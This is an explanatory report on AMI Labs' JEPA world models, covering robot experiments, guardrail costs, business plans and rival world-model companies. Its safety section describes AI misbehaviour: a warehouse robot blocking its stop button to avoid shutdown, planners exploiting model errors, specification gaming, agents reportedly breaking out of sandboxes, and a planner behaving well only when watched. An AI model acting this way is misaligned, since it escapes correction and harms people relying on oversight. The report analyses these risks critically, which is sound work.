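Much of this improvement comes from imitation. On four tasks, the policy succeeded 86.7% of the time without planning. When the researchers removed the policy and planned with LeWAM's world model alone, it performed about as well as LeWorldModel on Push-T and better on Cube. Planning still raised the success rate on Push-T by almost 15 percentage points. The experiments therefore support learning what to try from demonstrations and using a world model to improve on it.

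Fu and colleagues also tested LeWAM on a physical robot, with 30 attempts at each of three tasks. They compared it with Diffusion Policy, an established imitation method, and π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. They trained or adapted every system using their own recordings of people steering the robot.

| System | Pick up and place a T | Push-T | Stack tape | Successes out of 90 |
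|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 19 | 16 | 0 | 35 |
| LeWAM with a frozen V-JEPA 2.1 encoder | 15 | 12 | 5 | 32 |
| LeWAM | 16 | 8 | 6 | 30 |
| π0.5 | 14 | 3 | 9 | 26 |

The overall differences are small enough to be due to chance. LeWAM did as well as a much larger model while using about a thirteenth of the computation for each set of movements. Its encoder, trained from scratch, nearly matched one that had already learned from a huge amount of video. But the robot carried out the policy's suggestions directly, without planning. The trial is evidence that a JEPA can learn to imitate on real hardware, but it did not test whether planning with the world model would have helped.

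*Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) describes a different model from the same month, also called LeWAM. This model combines a learned policy with a world model in a similar way and improves average performance across its tasks. Its planning is still slow, and the paper leaves real-world data to future work.

### Short tasks and few objects

The success rates above 90% in these tests are for very short tasks. In most of LeWAM's simulations, the researchers used one frame of a recording as the start and the frame 25 steps later as the goal, and allowed the system 50 steps to get there. The goal was known to be reachable because it came from the same recording. With goals 100 steps away, LeWAM failed more than half the time.

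The test scenes contain few objects. V-JEPA 2's robots handled a cup and a box, and most of the simulations have one block, one cube or a dot. A small model usually learns a single environment and is then tested from new starting positions in it, so the 98% result on Push-T applies only to pushing one T-shaped block. Fu and colleagues trained or adapted LeWAM separately for every task and robot. V-JEPA 2 is the important exception because the same network did every task in two unfamiliar laboratories, though researchers helped it by choosing the images and camera position by hand.

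Researchers rely on simulation because moving a model to a real machine is slow, expensive and technically demanding. Simulations are good for finding out why a method fails, because researchers can change a single detail, such as the colour of a block. They are less informative about friction, worn grippers, reflections and people walking through the camera's view, all of which a factory robot would face from the start.

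The published evidence for JEPAs is also thin compared with that for rival methods. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) surveyed 200 papers on world models up to the end of June 2026. Of the 163 that built a system, 63 used diffusion and only 5 used joint-embedding prediction. The survey undercounts JEPAs because it concentrated on models that generate observations, and several of the papers that matter most to AMI Labs came out later.

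No one has yet shown that a single large model with this architecture can do many kinds of physical work in many places, over minutes instead of seconds. LeWorldModel and LeWAM have only 15 to 17 million parameters, so their results, good or bad, are weak evidence of how a much larger JEPA would perform. V-JEPA 2 had far more video and a far larger encoder, but its robot training used less than 62 hours of recordings, an amount that a factory with ten robot arms would produce in a single working day.

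## The claim that these systems will be controllable and safe

One of AMI Labs' four aims is for its systems to be "controllable and safe", and LeCun wants safety and control to come from the systems' design instead of from fine-tuning. But the experiments on JEPA planners mostly measure how often an agent reaches its goal, so they give little information about whether it would avoid hurting someone on the way.

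### How guardrail costs work

LeCun calls his proposal objective-driven AI. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total cost, and some of the costs, which he calls guardrails, exist to prevent harm. In the slides for his Brown University lecture, a task cost applies to the final predicted state and guardrail costs apply at the steps along the way. A simple version is

total cost = task cost + w × [g(s₁) + g(s₂) + … + g(s_T)]

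where s₁ to s_T are the states that the world model predicts after each action, g is the guardrail cost of a state, and w is a weight that an engineer chooses.

Suppose a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink while someone stands at the counter. The task cost is the number of moves, or 20 if the knife never arrives. The guardrail cost is zero if the blade stays at least one metre from the person. Otherwise, it is one minus the blade's closest distance in metres, so a blade that gets as close as 0.3 metres has a guardrail cost of 0.7.

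| Plan | Task cost | Sum of guardrail costs | Total, w = 2 | Total, w = 10 | Total, w = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the person | 4 | 1.2 | **6.4** | 16 | 244 |
| Around the table | 7 | 0.1 | 7.2 | **8** | 27 |
| Stay still | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | **20** |

The robot chooses the plan with the lowest total, shown in bold. With a weight of 10 it walks around the table, with 2 it brushes past the person, and with 200 it never does the job. An engineer can avoid having to find the right weight by setting a hard limit, such as having the planner reject any plan that brings the blade within 0.8 metres of a person.

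A language model has no such step, so its developers rely on fine-tuning to make harmful answers less likely. LeCun objects, in LeCun and Manyika, that this training always leaves a long tail of prompts uncovered. His design has two real advantages because it chooses actions by search. The guardrails also apply in unfamiliar situations, and an engineer can add one without retraining the world model. LeCun has since softened the contrast, saying at a press event in Seoul that fine-tuning can also stop language models from giving dangerous answers (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

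The guarantee depends on the system always planning before it acts. LeCun's 2022 design also has a faster mode for practised skills, which goes straight from perception to action. In Fu and colleagues' trial, the LeWAM robot carried out its policy's proposed actions without any search. A company that needs a fast robot will be tempted to skip planning too. It could still check each proposed action against the guardrails first, which would require one extra prediction.

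### Someone has to write the costs

The knife rule doesn't cover dropping the knife on someone's foot or leaving it where a child can reach it. Neither adds to the total, so the planner can choose a plan that leads to either one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an example of this problem in *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (Byrnes, 2026). A graduate student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, which made it win by default. This met the student's stated goal, which was to win. Byrnes argues that a computer runs the cost function as written, and that a better search only finds more of the ways the written version differs from the intended one.

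LeCun came close to making the same point in October 2026, when Forlini asked him about an incident in July in which agents built by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments that should have contained them. He meant this as reassurance, since in his view better engineering would have prevented the break-in. But an agent that breaks into another company while doing what it was asked is a good example of a badly specified task. A guardrail cost on contacting outside computers might have stopped it, but only if someone had anticipated the need for one.

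### Hazards that the model doesn't represent

The guardrail in the kitchen example needs the distance between a blade and a person, which may not be easy to read from a JEPA's embedding. *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem, pointing out that a JEPA's predictions do not directly show whether a robot will satisfy physical constraints.

Their system adds two networks to a frozen world model. One converts the predicted embeddings into relative motion, and the other identifies unsafe areas from the camera image. The system then measures the errors in its motion predictions on other recordings and widens each predicted path accordingly. For instance, if 95% of past errors at a given moment were under 20 centimetres, it could add a margin of 20 centimetres on each side. A shield checks the widened paths against the physical limits during the search and again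 before the vehicle acts.

Kim and colleagues tested this on simulated parking, where it succeeded in 84.4% of attempts with a car, 82.3% with a tractor and trailer, and 99.0% in a photorealistic scene. They observed no violations of the limits. This is the best evidence so far that LeCun's kind of guardrail can work on a JEPA. But the margins are only as reliable as the recordings used to set them, and a car park has few kinds of hazard, all visible.

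Other hazards are invisible to a camera. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) distinguishes two ways this can make a guardrail fail. In an estimation gap, the system can't tell that it is already breaking a rule, for example because an ordinary camera doesn't show how hot a pan is. In a prediction gap, the system would recognise an accident once it happened but can't foresee it. It can see a spill, for example, but can't predict whether tipping a bottle will cause one if it can't tell whether the bottle is full. The robot needs another sensor, such as a thermometer, or has to treat every pan as hot, because more guardrails don't help in either case.

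JEPA training can also lose information that the camera did record. In Klindt and colleagues' simulated arm, the embedding kept no information about the angle of one joint, so a guardrail that relied on the embedding could not have limited that joint's movement.

### Planners that find the model's mistakes

If the world model wrongly predicts that the person at the counter will step back, the straight route scores 4 instead of 16, low enough to beat the detour. If the model wrongly predicts danger on a safe route, the robot only takes a longer route. The search therefore favours plans whose danger the model underestimates.

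Tian and colleagues measured how often planners settle on plans that work only in the model. They tested 13 combinations of world model, task and planning method, all with released JEPA-type models in simulation. In seven of the combinations, the final plan failed on between 14% and 68% of the problems that an earlier plan in the same search had solved. Whenever they could compare the two plans, the failing one had scored better in the model's predictions.

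Limiting each action to the range in the training data helped only partly. On the Wall task, the planner then lost 37% of the problems it had solved, down from 52%. On Cube, it still lost 16%, because those plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

These were failures to reach a goal, and nobody has run the same test on guardrails. But the guardrail cost function uses the same predictions as the task cost function, so the same errors can affect it. LeCun told Manyika that future systems should be able to predict how reliable their own predictions are, which would help. He added that a system unsure of an action's outcome should take the action and learn from the result, which is reasonable when a mistake would be harmless but not when a robot is holding a knife.

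The most effective fixes keep the planner close to its training data. *Skill-JEPA* (2026) attributes the errors to action sequences unlike those in the training data, and has the planner choose among learned skills that translate into realistic movements. Byrnes doubts that developers would accept such limits for long, because the main appeal of a system that searches is that it can find original plans. LeCun said in Seoul that robots should be able to do things they were never trained to do. Restricting robots to familiar movements would make them safer, but it would also limit the ability he wants them to have.

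### Byrnes's critique of the 2022 paper

The agent's drives in LeCun's 2022 paper include pain, hunger, curiosity and pleasure in human company. LeCun wanted them to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour could not drift. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) argues that several of these drives would work against human control.

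Hunger in a robot, for example, means a low battery. If a capable planner predicts that its owners might not recharge it, it has a reason to persuade them to do so, or to make sure it can recharge without asking. This is an example of instrumental convergence, the argument that power, resources and survival are useful for almost any goal.

A planner could resist being shut down without having a will to live. Suppose a warehouse robot predicts a 10% chance that a supervisor will press the stop button before it finishes, and an unfinished job carries a penalty of 20. Leaving the button alone has an expected penalty of 2. If parking a pallet in front of the button carries a penalty of 1, the planner parks the pallet. An engineer can forbid this trick with another guardrail, but Byrnes is concerned about a planner good enough to find tricks that nobody has listed.

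LeCun's paper also proposes social drives, such as finding people's pain unpleasant, but describes them in only a few phrases, so Byrnes had to guess how they would work. In his version, people rate video frames for human joy, praise and pain. A network learns to predict these ratings, and engineers then freeze it inside the cost module. Byrnes imagines a robot earning excellent ratings by keeping people strapped to beds on heroin drips while they thank it. The robot might also discover that the network wrongly gives even better ratings to films with certain odd textures.

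One reader objected that the cost module receives the world model's embeddings, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might ease the problem but not remove it. He added that if the world model keeps learning, the meaning of its embeddings will change, but a cost module that never changes will still interpret them the old way. Another commenter suggested training separate networks to translate the embeddings into text that people can check, and having the world model learn slowly enough for the rest of the system to keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023) proposes changes to the architecture for the same purpose.

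Only one part of the critique has experimental support. Tian and colleagues' results show on a small scale that a planner exploits errors in a learned model, as Byrnes expected. The other part, that a planner would try to avoid being switched off, is still an argument about much more capable systems. No JEPA planner has done this, and none could have, because their world models contain a block, a cube or a dot but don't include a supervisor.

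### LeCun's replies

In a *Scientific American* article he co-wrote, LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence doesn't create that drive any more than horns do. He is right that intelligence alone doesn't make anything want power. But the warehouse robot blocks the button without any drive to dominate, because doing so lets it finish its job.

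His other reply is that engineers make machines safe by correcting them step by step. In a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he compared the risk to that of aeroplanes and said a properly engineered system was extremely unlikely to cause major harm. In Seoul he said that, with suitable safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so a machine able to rule humanity could not appear suddenly.

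The claim is convincing for the robots that AMI Labs might sell in the next few years. If a robot arm swings too close to someone, people can see it happen, and an engineer can raise the weight on the guardrail for keeping a safe distance the same day. The factory can also keep its fences and emergency stops, which work regardless of what the AI predicts.

In a 2026 article, Byrnes accepts that people can fix today's systems by turning them off and changing them. He argues that a more capable planner would foresee this and behave well while someone was watching. Even if weaker systems showed clear warning signs, he doubts that developers would know what to do about them. Researchers have patched search-based programs one exploit at a time for decades without learning how to write a cost function that reliably makes a system value human welfare. He names AMI Labs among the groups taking the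 most dangerous route to human-level AI, and is less worried about language models because they mostly imitate people. LeCun considers language models the more dangerous of the two. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists, but says researchers must find it before they make such planners more powerful.

The aeroplane comparison also has a drawback for LeCun, because flying became safe through accident investigations, compulsory testing and independent regulators, and AMI Labs hasn't said which standards it would accept.

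### LeCun, Hinton and Bengio on extinction

In Forlini's interview for Fortune of 1 October 2026, LeCun says he has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents with rogue agents, which he calls "totally preventable". Fortune's headline applies "zero concerns" to human extinction, which he says doesn't worry him "at all". He calls Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "deluded", and says that warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman frighten the public for no good reason. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reports his concern that some high school students are depressed because they take such predictions seriously.

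The two researchers who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun disagree. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, reports Geoffrey Hinton's example of an AI told to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might decide to get rid of people. A really smart one would realise nobody meant that, but Hinton thinks it might still take control from humans "because that's the way to get stuff done". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Yoshua Bengio's warning that machines with "preservation goals" of their own could drive humanity extinct within ten years.

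Other eminent researchers side with LeCun too. Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer who now works in Paris, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. He wouldn't call the idea absurd, but he thinks it does great harm when it dominates public debate.

Much of LeCun's confidence rests on the weakness of current AI. He said in Seoul that it isn't smart enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, it mostly reproduces what people already know. This argument is about language models, and it would no longer apply if AMI Labs built machines that understand the world and plan in it. For those machines, he relies on guardrails and on people staying in charge. He told Manyika that "we will still be their boss" even when AI systems are better than scientists at solving individual problems.

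### What AMI Labs has published about safety

By early December 2026, AMI Labs did not appear to have published a safety framework, a safety evaluation or the name of anyone responsible for safety. A safety framework is a company's public policy on which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have one. None of the seven leaders listed on AMI Labs' home page has safety in their job title.

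This is understandable for a company with no product, whose published models are small and push blocks around in simulations. But in his Brown slides, LeCun gives the company's long-term aim as becoming "the main provider of intelligent systems", and lists healthcare, aerospace and defence among the applications.

AMI Labs' early research doesn't yet demonstrate the safety mechanism either. The driving planner that LeCun and Wancong Zhang developed with two colleagues had no guardrail against hitting another car.

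## How AMI Labs plans to make money

AMI Labs intends to start with basic research, let partners try early models on their own data, and later sell finished systems to industry. In the near term, it is targeting companies that run complex operations, including manufacturers, car makers, aerospace companies and pharmaceutical groups. LeCun wants to supply intelligent systems "regardless of what the application is", according to the Reuters report *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun’s AMI raises US$1.03 billion* (Paul and Rooprai, 2026).

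### Partners first, a universal model later

In an interview with WIRED, LeCun named Toyota and Samsung, both investors in AMI Labs, as examples of early partners. Partners know which mistakes would be expensive, and they have recordings of what their machines did and what happened next, which AMI Labs can't download from the internet.

LeCun eventually wants a "universal world model" that would work in any industry. The business may depend on it, because fitting a separate model to every factory is slow. Suppose a plant makes $200 million of goods a year, a world model raises its output by 1%, and the owner pays AMI Labs a quarter of the gain, or $500,000 a year. If three engineers costing $1 million each need a year to fit the model to that plant, AMI Labs needs six years of payments to earn back the $3 million. A universal model that cut the job to one engineer for one month would reduce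 that to two months.

Many manufacturers won't want to hand over their recordings. Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, describes Project Tapestry, which uses federated learning. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting changes to the model, so the recordings never leave the factory. The article also reports that LeCun, on a visit to Seoul in October, said Korea could contribute its manufacturing strength and AI talent.

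### When a product might arrive

Published dates for a product range from very soon to the 2030s, mostly because they refer to different events. In March 2026, LeBrun warned in TechCrunch that AMI Labs was not a typical start-up that could release a product in three months and have revenue in six. LeCun told WIRED the same month that the company would release its first models "quickly", though he didn't expect many people to notice. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* cites a July BBC interview in which LeCun said the company would refine its model for the rest of the year and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

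His longer estimate is three to five years for "fairly universal intelligent systems". AI Scroll's *The Man Who Raised $1 Billion* (2026) gives the same range for the whole shift away from language models. The Wikipedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs* says a product the company can sell is around five years away. Fortune (2025) reported that LeCun, before he founded the company, had said world models might take about a decade to mature.

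| Event | Estimate | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|
| Release of first models | "Quickly" | Not specified |
| First industrial uses | Hoped for in 2027 | 2027 |
| Fairly universal systems | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
| First saleable product | Around five years | 2030 or 2031 |

Most of these dates are consistent if the industrial uses in 2027 are trials with partners rather than ordinary sales. But at the early end of LeCun's range, AMI Labs would have a nearly universal system in 2029, a year or more before it had anything to sell. The company's launch text gives no dates.

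FutureSearch's median forecast for AMI Labs' first public product, model or programming interface is March 2028, with an 80% chance that it comes between June 2027 and June 2030. FutureSearch points out that AMI Labs could supply a partner privately long before any public release.

The later dates would strain the company's finances, because even a medium-sized laboratory could spend the seed money by autumn 2030. Sacra concludes that the business depends entirely on the seed money lasting until the research leads to products that companies will buy. AMI Labs could raise more, but investors would probably want to see a successful trial by then.

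### Trying a valve change on the model first

Industrial process control means keeping a continuous operation, such as a refinery or cement kiln, at the right temperatures, pressures and flows. LeCun discusses it in *AI for the Real World*, an interview by Gamble, an investor whose firm, Zetta, has put money into AMI Labs. LeCun expects industry to need world models because he thinks of it largely as running physical things.

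Suppose a chemical reactor must stay below 180°C. It is running at 160°C with its feed valve 40% open, and the operator wants more output. The world model takes in the reactor's sensor readings and a proposed valve setting, then predicts the temperatures that would follow. Suppose also that the temperature eventually settles at 160°C with the valve 40% open, 175°C at 50% and 190°C at 60%, and that every ten minutes it moves halfway from its current value to its final one. The operator tries four plans on the model.

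| Valve plan | Feed processed in 30 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 40% | 12 tonnes | 160°C | 160°C | 160°C |
| Open to 50% | 15 tonnes | 167.5°C | 171.3°C | 173.1°C |
| Open to 60% | 18 tonnes | 175°C | 182.5°C | 186.3°C |
| 60% for 10 minutes, then 50% | 16 tonnes | 175°C | 175°C | 175°C |

Opening the valve to 60% looks safe for ten minutes, but then the reactor exceeds its temperature limit. The last plan produces more output than holding the valve at 50%, and the reactor never goes above 175°C. The operator can compare all four plans without touching the real valve, and a planner could search thousands more, ruling out any that exceed the temperature limit.

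Large plants can already do this. Simple controllers adjust a valve based on the gap between the measured and desired temperatures. Refineries use model predictive control, with equations that engineers write or fit to plant tests, and such equations would handle this reactor easily. AMI Labs has a better chance where nobody can write good equations, such as in a furnace that burns mixed waste. A camera can record the flame and the next load of rubbish, but no formula can predict the heat from the image.

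A model trained on a plant's recordings has almost no examples of temperatures above the limit, where accurate predictions matter most, because operators close the feed valve when a reactor gets hot. The model can also get cause and effect wrong. If operators add cooling water whenever the temperature starts to climb, the recordings will often show more cooling water just before the reactor gets hotter, and the model could learn that the water heats it. Engineers can correct this by making small deliberate changes and recording the results, if the owner will accept some lost output.

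A monitoring system would be easier to sell than one that controls the plant, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a wrong valve setting can ruin a batch. In an article on EDB's website, LeCun says that AMI Labs' prototypes already recognise an impossible event in a video, such as a thrown ball turning into a cube. A plant could use the same method, comparing what the model predicts with what sensors observe, to raise an alarm when a pump behaves strangely. AMI Labs would have competition from IBM, which has also been developing world models for industrial equipment.

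### Robots in factories and homes

A robot's world model would use camera images to predict where each possible movement would leave the arm and nearby objects, so that a planner could choose a movement. Most factory robots today repeat programmed movements, which works well if every part arrives in the same place. World models would be more useful for jobs that vary, such as picking mixed parts out of a bin. Vision-language-action models are already an alternative for this work.

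Factories would need much better reliability than JEPA planners have shown. Meta's V-JEPA 2 failed in a fifth of its attempts to pick up and place a cup. If a robot handles 1,000 parts in a shift, even a 99% success rate leaves ten parts for a person to deal with.

LeCun expects domestic robots to come later. He told Reuters that they need "some level of common sense" about the physical world. Homes also vary more than factories and have no technician to reset a robot that gets stuck.

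### Nabla, the first partner

Nabla, the medical software company that LeBrun co-founded, sells an assistant that drafts medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. French Tech Journal reported that 85,000 physicians use it. In December 2025, Nabla announced an exclusive partnership that gives it first access to AMI Labs' world models (Nabla, 2025).

A false detail that a language model adds to a medical note can cause harm long after the appointment. If the assistant adds a penicillin allergy that the patient never mentioned, another doctor may later choose a worse antibiotic. A wrong dose could be more dangerous. If each of the 85,000 physicians produced ten notes a day and one note in 1,000 contained a serious fabrication, the doctors would have to catch 850 such notes every day when they checked the drafts.

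A world model wouldn't obviously solve this problem, since software can check whether the patient mentioned an allergy by comparing the note with the recording. World models are better suited to Nabla's next planned product, agents that take actions as well as write. Groll, Raison and Lebrun (2026), in *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models*, say they want these agents to be safe and auditable, meaning someone can check afterwards how the system reached a decision.

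Before ordering a drug, such an agent could use the model to predict how the patient's condition would change, based on test results, current medicines and the proposed dose. If the model predicted kidney damage, the agent could warn the doctor or suggest a lower dose. Hospitals now rely on the doctor's judgement and on software that checks prescriptions against lists of known interactions. Nabla may also plan to model how a clinic runs, since VentureBeat describes the aim as simulating "operational complexity" and reducing the mental load on staff.

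Medical records are difficult to learn from for much the same reason as plant recordings. Doctors give the strongest drugs to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die anyway. A model trained without data on how ill the patients were may wrongly attribute their deaths to the drugs. Giving patients random doses would address this, but it can only be done in an approved trial.

Nabla hopes to be the first to offer "FDA-certifiable" agents. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't use that term for medical software, which it clears, approves or otherwise authorises. Software that only drafts notes can generally avoid FDA review, but software that recommends a treatment may need it, which would add time and cost before Nabla could sell the new product.

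Delphine Groll, Nabla's chief operating officer, expects the company's future agents to use both language models and world models, according to AMIA, an association for medical informatics. LeBrun has also called the two complementary, though *The End of the LLM Era* (Pennic, 2026) presents the partnership as a bet on world models. In a combined system, a language model could keep writing the notes while a world model predicted the effects of a treatment.

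The partnership is weak evidence of demand, because the same people are on both sides of it. HLTH's *AMI and Nabla Advance ‘World Models’ to Power Agentic Healthcare AI* (2026) reports that LeBrun runs AMI Labs while remaining Nabla's chairman and chief AI scientist. Nabla's article, published a day earlier, still listed him as chief executive. LeCun is a founding investor in Nabla and has long advised it, and Cathay Innovation has invested in both companies.

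This helps AMI Labs because LeBrun knows what doctors complain about and the company can test early models without a long negotiation. But the price Nabla pays moves money between the two companies' shareholders, so someone other than LeBrun should set it. If the exclusive terms stop AMI Labs from selling to other makers of medical software, it has also given up much of the healthcare market before learning what that market is worth.

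### Smart glasses and the talks with Meta

LeCun told Reuters in March that he was talking with Meta about using the technology in its Ray-Ban smart glasses, and called this "one of the shorter term potential applications". Reuters did not report a signed agreement. Built In had also named Meta as a possible early customer.

The glasses would supply video from the wearer's point of view. The model would predict what the wearer was about to do and what would happen next, and the assistant would decide whether to speak. For instance, it could warn a cook reaching for a hot pan. Assistants in today's glasses mostly answer questions about what the camera sees, using models that combine language and images.

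Glasses are a sensible early product because they don't physically act on anything. A bad suggestion is annoying, but the wearer can ignore it. Too many mistaken warnings would still make people switch the assistant off, and V-JEPA 2 usually failed to predict a cook's next action even with five guesses.

Meta may not need to buy this from AMI Labs, since its own researchers are still developing LeCun's architecture. AMI Labs would have to offer something better than Meta could build itself, or something Meta didn't want its researchers to spend time on.

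Glasses also film people who never agreed to it. *Are there humans in world models?* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, examines the privacy and ethical questions that world models raise, with particular attention to LeCun's approach. A JEPA's embeddings leave out much of the visual detail, which could help protect privacy. But glasses that keep a record of where the wearer met someone still store information about that person, even if they delete the video.

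### Licences, secrecy and a model called AMI Video

Built In reports that AMI Labs plans to license products while continuing to publish research. Sacra's analysts go further and describe a paid programming interface that would let customers send data to AMI Labs' computers, and models that customers could run on their own computers. This is a reasonable guess, but AMI Labs doesn't appear to have confirmed it or published any prices.

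Factories would probably prefer to run the models themselves. A controller that depends on an internet connection could lose its predictions during a valve change, and sending out every sensor reading could reveal how a company makes its products. An online interface would suit early experiments better, because an engineer could try the model on old recordings before buying any hardware.

Some coverage of the launch said the company's first project was a model called AMI Video, which would learn physical laws from video. The name doesn't appear in the Reuters report or in AMI Labs' launch text, so it remains unconfirmed.

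The company has revealed little about its products since then. FutureSearch found that the updates page on AMI Labs' website still had only one entry, the launch notice. In TechCrunch's September 2026 article "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets", Michael Rabbat, who leads the world model work, said the company was in a research and building phase. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), which covered LeCun's interview with Forlini in October, described the company as building world models for industry and named no product.

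Part of this silence may come from partners, since a manufacturer testing a new control system has good reason to hide it from competitors. AMI Labs may also have little that a customer could use yet. Fortune (2026) noted that the near-term uses of world models are less apparent than those of AI coding tools. A plant owner may need months of trials before letting a world model control a valve, whereas a programmer can test a coding tool in an afternoon.

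## Competing world-model companies and the forecast of a buzzword

AMI Labs has no product yet, but several other companies already offer what they call world models. Most of these are generative, meaning they predict the future as video or a 3D scene, while a JEPA predicts only an embedding of it. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 comes from an older line of research that uses a world model to train an agent.

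| System | Developer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 4 | Google DeepMind | A text description or an image, then live instructions | Video with sound |
| Cosmos | Nvidia | Earlier video and, in robot tests, a proposed action | Video of what follows |
| Marble | World Labs | Text, an image, a video or a spatial sketch | A 3D scene |
| Atlas | World Labs | Text, images, video or 3D data, and a camera path | Images, video or a 3D scene |
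| Dreamer 4 | Google DeepMind | Recordings of a video game, then the game itself | Moves in the game |

### Video generated frame by frame

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, turns a text prompt into a place that a user can explore with a keyboard. According to TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind's Genie 3* (2025), the model is autoregressive, like a language model. It generates each frame from the history of earlier frames and the user's latest key press.

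Genie 3 produces 24 frames a second, each with 1,280 × 720 pixels and three colour values per pixel, or about 2.8 million numbers per frame. LeWorldModel's predictor outputs 192 numbers per step. Genie 3's extra numbers form images that people can view, but TechTalks doubted that such an expensive model would have valuable uses soon.

Genie 3 also stores no 3D model of the place it shows. If a user walks past a red door and comes back, the door will still be red only if the network correctly uses the earlier frames that showed it. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and World Labs co-founder, gives a more severe example in the company's *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026). The buildings in a generated drone shot may look flawless from above but become incoherent when someone tries to drive through the streets below.

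Genie 4 followed on 28 October 2026. It was Google's first real-time world model with sound, Gangwar reported in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (2026). At first only selected testers could use it, but Google has since opened it to some paying subscribers and to programmers. Users can change the weather or add a character while the scene is running. On its *Genie 4* page, Google DeepMind suggests using it for film-making, teaching, design and training software agents.

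The same page lists the model's weaknesses: a session lasts about a minute, objects and details drift as it goes on, and scenes with several interacting agents are still difficult. 蒋 wrote that users could roam a Genie 3 world for several minutes, so shorter sessions may be the tradeoff for the newer model's realism.

Google DeepMind has also tried Genie 4 in robotics. One of its Gemini models writes a multi-step plan, and Genie 4 receives each step as a text caption while it renders a video of the plan. But a caption such as "pick up the pipette" doesn't specify how far each joint should turn, so a robot couldn't use the caption to choose between two ways of gripping the pipette.

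Nvidia aims Cosmos more directly at machines. *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* (Shao, 2026) lists it alongside the company's tools for robot simulation and its computers for running AI on robots. A developer could use a video generator to create scenes that would be dangerous to film, such as a child running in front of a car. When Meta tested Cosmos as a planner, it was far slower than V-JEPA 2 and never completed a pick-and-place task.

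### 3D scenes from World Labs

Li is known for ImageNet, a huge image database that helped make deep learning possible. She started World Labs in 2024, and its product Marble produces a scene in two forms. One is a cloud of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged coloured blobs that a computer can draw from any angle. The other is a collision mesh, a surface of flat polygons. A physics engine, a program that calculates motion from equations, uses the mesh to detect when objects touch.

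The scene has an explicit shape, so the red door stays where it is when the user looks away, which is useful to architects, film-makers and game developers. A robot can also practise in such a scene without breaking anything. World Labs' *Research & Insights* page lists a July 2026 post on this method, which the company calls real-to-sim-to-real. It involves copying a real place into a simulation, training the robot there and returning the robot to the real place.

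Shape errors matter more in a simulation than in a film. Li warns that generated geometry can look correct even when surfaces pass through each other or objects are the wrong size, and the physics then makes no sense. If Marble makes an 8 cm mug 10% too wide, the 8.8 cm mug won't fit in a gripper that opens to 8.5 cm, and the robot learns that it can't pick up mugs. A collision mesh also doesn't show whether a box is full or empty. These faults are hard to train away because recordings that include shape, material and physical properties are far scarcer than ordinary video.

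On 1 September 2026, World Labs introduced Atlas, which combines frame-by-frame generation with 3D structure. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a network that ties each input image to a position in space and generates new views consistent with all the input images. The network can produce a minute of high-resolution video along a camera path the user draws, as well as explicit 3D output. World Labs says Atlas beats models built only for 3D reconstruction.

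In one World Labs demonstration, Atlas generated an aerial view from a single photograph of a garden. It put the garden in the right place but made up everything else. Adding a second photograph corrected the cottage next door, and a third corrected the main house. World Labs says two or three images are typically enough for a faithful copy, and the model can use more than a hundred. Made-up buildings are acceptable in a film, but a delivery robot might plan a route to a house that doesn't exist.

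The camera path is also a limited kind of action, because moving a camera changes only the view. A robot needs to know what happens when it pushes a cup, and a simulation built from Atlas's 3D output would normally use a physics engine to calculate that.

### Dreamer 4 and practice inside the model

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and training makes the successful ones more likely. This is slow on a real robot, where a million ten-second attempts would take 116 days without a break. The Dreamer systems practice mostly inside a learned model, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did when learning to dodge fireballs.

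Google DeepMind released Dreamer 4 in September 2025. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from many videos of people playing, then improved its behaviour by trial and error in that model. According to 蒋, it learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, including gathering materials and making tools, in a landscape that is new every time. 蒋 adds that it needed no demonstrations, which is misleading because videos of people playing are a kind of demonstration, even if nobody made them to teach this task.

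LeCun's planner searches for actions when it has to act. Dreamer searches in advance, so it can act quickly, but unlike the planner it generally needs more training for a new goal.

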